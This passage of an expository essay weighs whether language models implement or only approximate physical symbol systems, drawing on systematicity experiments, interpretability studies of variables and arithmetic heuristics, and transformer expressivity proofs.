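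The amount of data networks need is a more serious difficulty. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while language models learn from trillions and perform noticeably worse when trained on only a human amount. People may therefore start with something that networks lack, and built-in symbols are one candidate. Networks are also less consistent than a rule-follower would be. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalization can alter whether a language model gives an unsafe answer. Griffiths and colleagues reply that people also follow rules imperfectly, and that the right training can give a network many of the biases that seemed to require symbols.

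### The dispute over systematicity

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni gave important evidence for that reply and said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge about systematicity. They invented a small language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles.

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | each names one colour | "dax" gives red |
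| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" gives red red red |
| blicket | puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | "wif blicket dax" gives green red green |
| kiki | swaps whatever stands before it and after it | "dax kiki lug" gives blue red |

The words combine, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue green red green. The word "zup" appeared in the study examples only by itself, next to its colour. Someone who understands the language should be able to use "zup" in all the other constructions straight away. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then answered ten new questions, getting 80.7% exactly right. Many of their errors came from translating each word into a single circle.

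Lake and Baroni then trained a standard network with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle had its own randomly generated rules, and the network received the study examples and the question together as one string. Because the meanings of words like "dax" kept changing, the network could not do well by memorizing them and had to get better at working them out from examples. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning, or learning to learn. They also mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The weights stayed fixed during the test.

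The best of ten training runs produced a network that answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right, close to the human figure, and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. It had no added symbolic machinery. But a symbolic model that included the human biases predicted people's answers on this task about as well, so the result doesn't show that people think the way the network does. Lake and Baroni also reported that their method failed completely on benchmark tests with longer outputs or more complex sentence structures. They concluded that meta-learning would not enable a standard network to solve kinds of puzzles it had not practised.

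Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that, apart from the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation puzzles used combinations of rules that had already occurred in training. On its three worst puzzles, the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In one of them, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "three times".

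In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas published a more thorough retest. They kept the original study examples, generated 100 new test strings, and tried each string under every assignment of words to colours. The network solved 51 strings under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. It could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but often failed when "dax" replaced the first "zup". On the altered string it was right 62% of the time when the sparingly used colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A system that had learned the rules should be equally accurate whatever the colour.

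The network also could not learn repetition rules outside its training range of 2 to 8. It failed at rules that repeat a circle nine times or leave it as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those rules.

The failures on ordinary strings, with familiar rules and colours, undermine Lake and Baroni's claim of human-like systematicity. The failures outside the trained range are less damaging than they look, because Lake and Baroni had said in 2023 that their method had this limit. Lake privately suggested shuffling the study examples, in case their fixed order was causing the trouble. Shuffling raised accuracy on the altered "zup" string from 46% to 64%, but it also showed that the network was sensitive to the order of the examples, another irrelevant detail. Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a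 reply.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new strings to people, so the size of the gap between people and the network is unknown. More importantly, they retested one small model, not current language models, which can have a million times as many weights. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 58% when Lake and Baroni tested it on their task, but that result is old and the technology is changing quickly. Even a perfect score would not have ended the argument. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that benchmarks mostly test systematic behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations.

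### Networks that use symbolic tools

A language model that miscounts repetitions can still write a one-line program that repeats a circle nine times. Many of the strongest AI systems now write and run code, search databases, operate other software and submit proofs to a checker. The scores on the Remote Labor Index are for models combined with such tools. 新智元 reports that in the July 2026 round, each agent had 24 hours and tools for operating a computer. Claude Fable 5's setup also included a second agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the client's brief and sent faulty work back.

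LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, provide a particularly clear example of Newell and Simon's scheme of a generator and a test, with a neural network as the generator. They wanted to explain the wrong answers people give to puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a grid of colours. They gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and one person's wrong answer, and the model proposed changes to a few lines of the program. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced that wrong answer exactly. The method found programs for 49% of the wrong answers they analysed. On some puzzles they also tried every possible one-line change, more than 16 million in all, and that search explained only about half as many answers as the language model's proposals did.

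Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that networks need symbols, sees this as vindication. In his essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that leading models did better when they could run code. Marcus and others had for years recommended "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine networks with symbolic methods, while much of the industry relied on making networks larger. The evidence also seems to support Nilsson's expectation that human-level systems would have both neural and symbolic parts.

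The usual answer is that the network controls the symbolic tools. People chose MYCIN's symbols and wrote its rules, whereas in a current system the network decides whether a program would help, writes it, chooses what each variable stands for and decides how to use the result. The interpreter runs the code without any information about its purpose. So Marcus seems right that symbolic methods are very useful, but this is a weaker claim than that intelligence requires them.

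On the narrow reading, a network together with its code interpreter and files is a physical symbol system, as the whole Navlab van was. But this supports the necessity claim only if the system could not do without its symbolic tools. Mathematics offers a partial test. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in a formal language and had a program check them, helped reach silver-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. A year later the company's gold-medal-level system wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without a formal checker. Freelance work is a harder case, because no agent could deliver a building design without drawing software. A human architect couldn't either, though, and few people would conclude that the software is part of the architect's mind.

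## Whether language models are symbol systems on the inside

Testing the necessity claim requires analysing how an intelligent system works inside. In 1975 nobody could examine a brain closely enough for that. A language model is easier to analyse, at least if its developer has published the weights. Researchers can read every number inside the network, change some of them and see how the answer changes.

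### Variables and the words that fill them

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) analysed Meta's Llama3-70B. They showed it two short patterns and an unfinished third. Under the ABA rule the last word repeats the first, as in "cup tree cup", and under the ABB rule it repeats the second, as in "cup tree tree". They picked the words at random, so the model couldn't succeed by knowing which words usually occur together. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly. Gary Marcus used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

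Three groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, are mainly responsible for completing the pattern. Heads in the early layers label the last word of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matches. Heads in the middle layers use these labels to predict which variable comes next. Heads in later layers then look up the word that fills this variable in the unfinished pattern, much as a list-processing program follows an address to the data stored there.

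It is hard to tell a variable from its contents, because the last "cup" in "cup tree cup" is both a particular word and an instance of A. Yang and colleagues separated the two by running the model on one prompt, saving some of its activations, and pasting them into the same place during a run on another prompt. Suppose the receiving prompt is "cup tree cup, road fish", to which the answer is "road". (The real prompts had two complete examples.)

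| Prompt that supplies the activations | Its own answer | New answer if the activations carry the variable | New answer if they carry the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree cup cup, fish road | road (ABB) | fish | road |
| cup tree cup, fish road | fish (ABA) | road | fish |

Swaps in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "fish" on prompts like those in the top row, so the activations there carried the variable. On prompts like those in the bottom row, swaps in later layers had this effect, so those layers carried the word. Disabling the most important heads in any one group quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers did not do this until almost all of them were disabled.

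This is the best evidence so far that a language model can develop something like symbols without anyone building them in. But the variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think the model probably carries out the three steps approximately.

### Where the variables come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. To test for a variable, they averaged a network's activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the averages to the activations on a new prompt. If the network stores the role separately from the word, it should now answer by the opposite rule. They call the share of prompts where this happens the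 flip rate.

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary, with two rules | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 words |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of words that always had the same role in training | near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

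Some of these comparisons are less informative than they look. The networks trained on 200 examples failed completely on new prompts, so their lack of a usable variable is unsurprising. The ten rules were also five words long instead of three, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

Some networks solved the task without symbols. One with a 50-word vocabulary reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb think this network first used simple statistics about the words. Such solutions can be fragile. Networks trained on a small vocabulary in which every word had a fixed role could no longer apply the rule when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

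Li and Webb also removed features that seemed useful for handling symbols from the transformer, the standard design of language models. The flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even plain multilayer networks with no attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, though they needed about twice as many training steps. Li and Webb therefore credit varied data rather than architecture.

Their networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama3-70B, the labelling of words as variables, and applied the rule in a different way. Because there were only two rules, the edit might also have just switched the network between "copy the first word" and "copy the second". That would fall short of building expressions. A second task, in which networks had to remember which attribute belonged to which of two people, gave similar results.

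### Heuristics where one might expect a rule

Llama3-70B doesn't seem to do arithmetic by following a general rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how it and three smaller models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out the steps. They found many neurons that each respond to a rough pattern. One neuron in the smaller Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond to an even first number or a particular digit. The correct answer, 158, becomes the most probable because many of these neurons each raise its probability slightly.

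In Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of them as heuristics of this sort. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that heuristic applied to. The model had no single subtraction procedure to disable. However, a number such as 226 is a single token in these models, so they could not easily use the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

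These heuristics also work across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that largely the same neurons handle a sum whether it appears as an equation, a word problem or computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

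Looking things up by variable can also be unreliable. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model can use the fact that pie is in the second clause to find Ann. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that with 20 such clauses, this method explained only about 20% of the behaviour for clauses in the middle. The nine models they tested combined it with two others, one that uses the word "pie" and one that points directly to "Ann". A LISP pointer, by contrast, works equally well wherever the item is in the list.

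There is also reason for caution about the middle-layer heads in Llama3-70B. Yang and colleagues found that these are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", activity patterns that make a model perform a task such as giving opposites. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, showed in related models that function vectors depend heavily on the format of the question. Adding the vector for opposites from ordinary English prompts while Llama 3.1 70B was processing "salty" raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Other heads represented the idea of an opposite more consistently across formats but had less influence on the answer.

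So a single model can have a fairly clean variable for one task and a collection of rough rules for another. Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks and from open models much less capable than today's best models, which may work differently.

### Checking the 1976 definition

Implementing a variable perfectly would not be enough to make a network a physical symbol system, because Newell and Simon's definition has five conditions. Whether a language model meets them depends on whether the system being judged is the network during a single pass, a model that writes out its reasoning, or an agent with files and a code interpreter.

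| Condition | Single pass through fixed weights | Model that writes out its reasoning | Agent with files and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol may designate any expression | Partly: arbitrary words can fill a role | Mostly: the model can also define new terms | Yes |
| Some expression designates every process | No | Partly: instructions can trigger many learned skills, but not each internal operation | Yes for programs, partly for the network |
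| The system can build and alter any expression | No | It can write any text, but alters it only by writing a new version | Yes |
| Expressions are stable | No: each layer changes the activations | Yes, while the text remains in view | Yes |
| The number of expressions is essentially unbounded | No | Only up to the length of text the model can take in | Yes, as on any computer |

A single pass through the model most clearly fails to qualify as a symbol system in Newell's sense, which can carry out any computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of steps before producing a token, however long the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this confines it to problems that shallow circuits can solve, a class known as TC⁰. If standard conjectures are right, this class excludes some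 simple step-by-step tasks, such as working out where five cups have ended up after an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

Writing out intermediate steps changes this because the model can read its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many steps it may write:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine with a fixed, finite number of states, which is enough for the cups.
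- If it may grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. In the method Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the transformer writes a token for each of the machine's moves, recording what the machine did. To find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, the transformer adds up all the past movements to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. The transformer never erases older records, but it uses only the newest one for each position, so a system that can only add text can still, in effect, modify an expression.

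The early proofs made idealized assumptions about attention, or required numerical precision that grows with the length of the computation. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that a transformer of fixed size and precision can carry out any computation a Turing machine can if its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, is long enough. They also proved that the window has to grow only with the memory a computation needs, not with the time it takes. Real windows are finite, but so is the memory of ordinary computers, which Newell and Simon counted as symbol systems if they had enough of it. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) extends this line of work to networks that do part of the simulation in their hidden activations instead of in written tokens, so the expressions in such a system need not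 be readable text.

These results all concern what some set of weights could do. They don't show that training finds such weights or that a model relies on the reasoning it writes down. They make it plausible that a language model can be organized as a symbol system, but the necessity claim is about how an intelligent system actually works.

### Do the symbols mean anything?

The five conditions are of little use if the expressions don't designate anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to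 more unknown characters. He proposed connecting basic symbols to things through perception, perhaps with neural networks. Rodney Brooks argued the same year that intelligence has to be grounded in the physical world through sensing and acting.

Nilsson replied in 2007 that Newell and Simon's definition already requires this contact, because designation depends on it. A machine whose marks have no connection with parcels has no symbols for parcels, however well it shuffles the marks. This is a good answer to Harnad and Brooks, because it means they described what a physical symbol system needs rather than refuting the hypothesis. It doesn't answer Searle, who denied that even a robot with cameras and motors would understand anything merely by running a program. But the hypothesis is about intelligent action, and Searle assumes that his room gives perfectly good answers.

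A language model without tools has indirect contact with the world. What it writes about Paris depends on Paris because people who knew the city wrote some of the training text, and Newell allowed for objects that are out of reach when a process runs. But if someone moves a particular parcel after training, the model's weights don't change. An agent that can query the delivery company's database will give a different answer after the move, so its expression designates the parcel's location as the delivery robot's did.

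### Three verdicts

One view is that language models implement symbols. Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network seems to reason abstractly by developing its own symbol processing. They also take their results as evidence against the claim that symbol processing has to be innate. Another view, closer to those of Smolensky and of Griffiths and his colleagues, is that networks only approximate symbolic rules.

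Paul Rosenbloom, who developed the Soar cognitive architecture with Newell and John Laird, proposed a third option in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023): replacing the original hypothesis with one about hybrid symbol systems, a wider class that combines discrete symbols with numerical processing. A language model could then be a symbol system without resembling a LISP program at every level.

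If a network implements symbols, a symbolic program should predict its answers, including its mistakes, and the program's variables should stay the same when the wording, format or list length changes. If the network only approximates symbols, some errors should still depend on irrelevant details, and no such program should fit exactly. Reliably changing the answer by editing an internal representation is not enough to decide between these views. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that an edit can work, and work again on new data, without showing that the representation is the same across formats.

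So far the evidence favours the view that language models approximate symbol systems within a single pass rather than implement them. Yang and colleagues found traces of particular words in the variables, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a weighted mixture of three mechanisms to predict their models' answers well. A stronger model whose variables passed all these tests would strengthen the case for implementation.

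Rosenbloom's proposal is harder to test in this way because it allows both exact symbols and graded numerical processes. It would gain support if researchers found that a model needed both, for example if removing either one destroyed the model's ability to reason. The clearest evidence against it would be a generally intelligent system with no discrete symbols. A language model cannot be that system because it reads and writes tokens.
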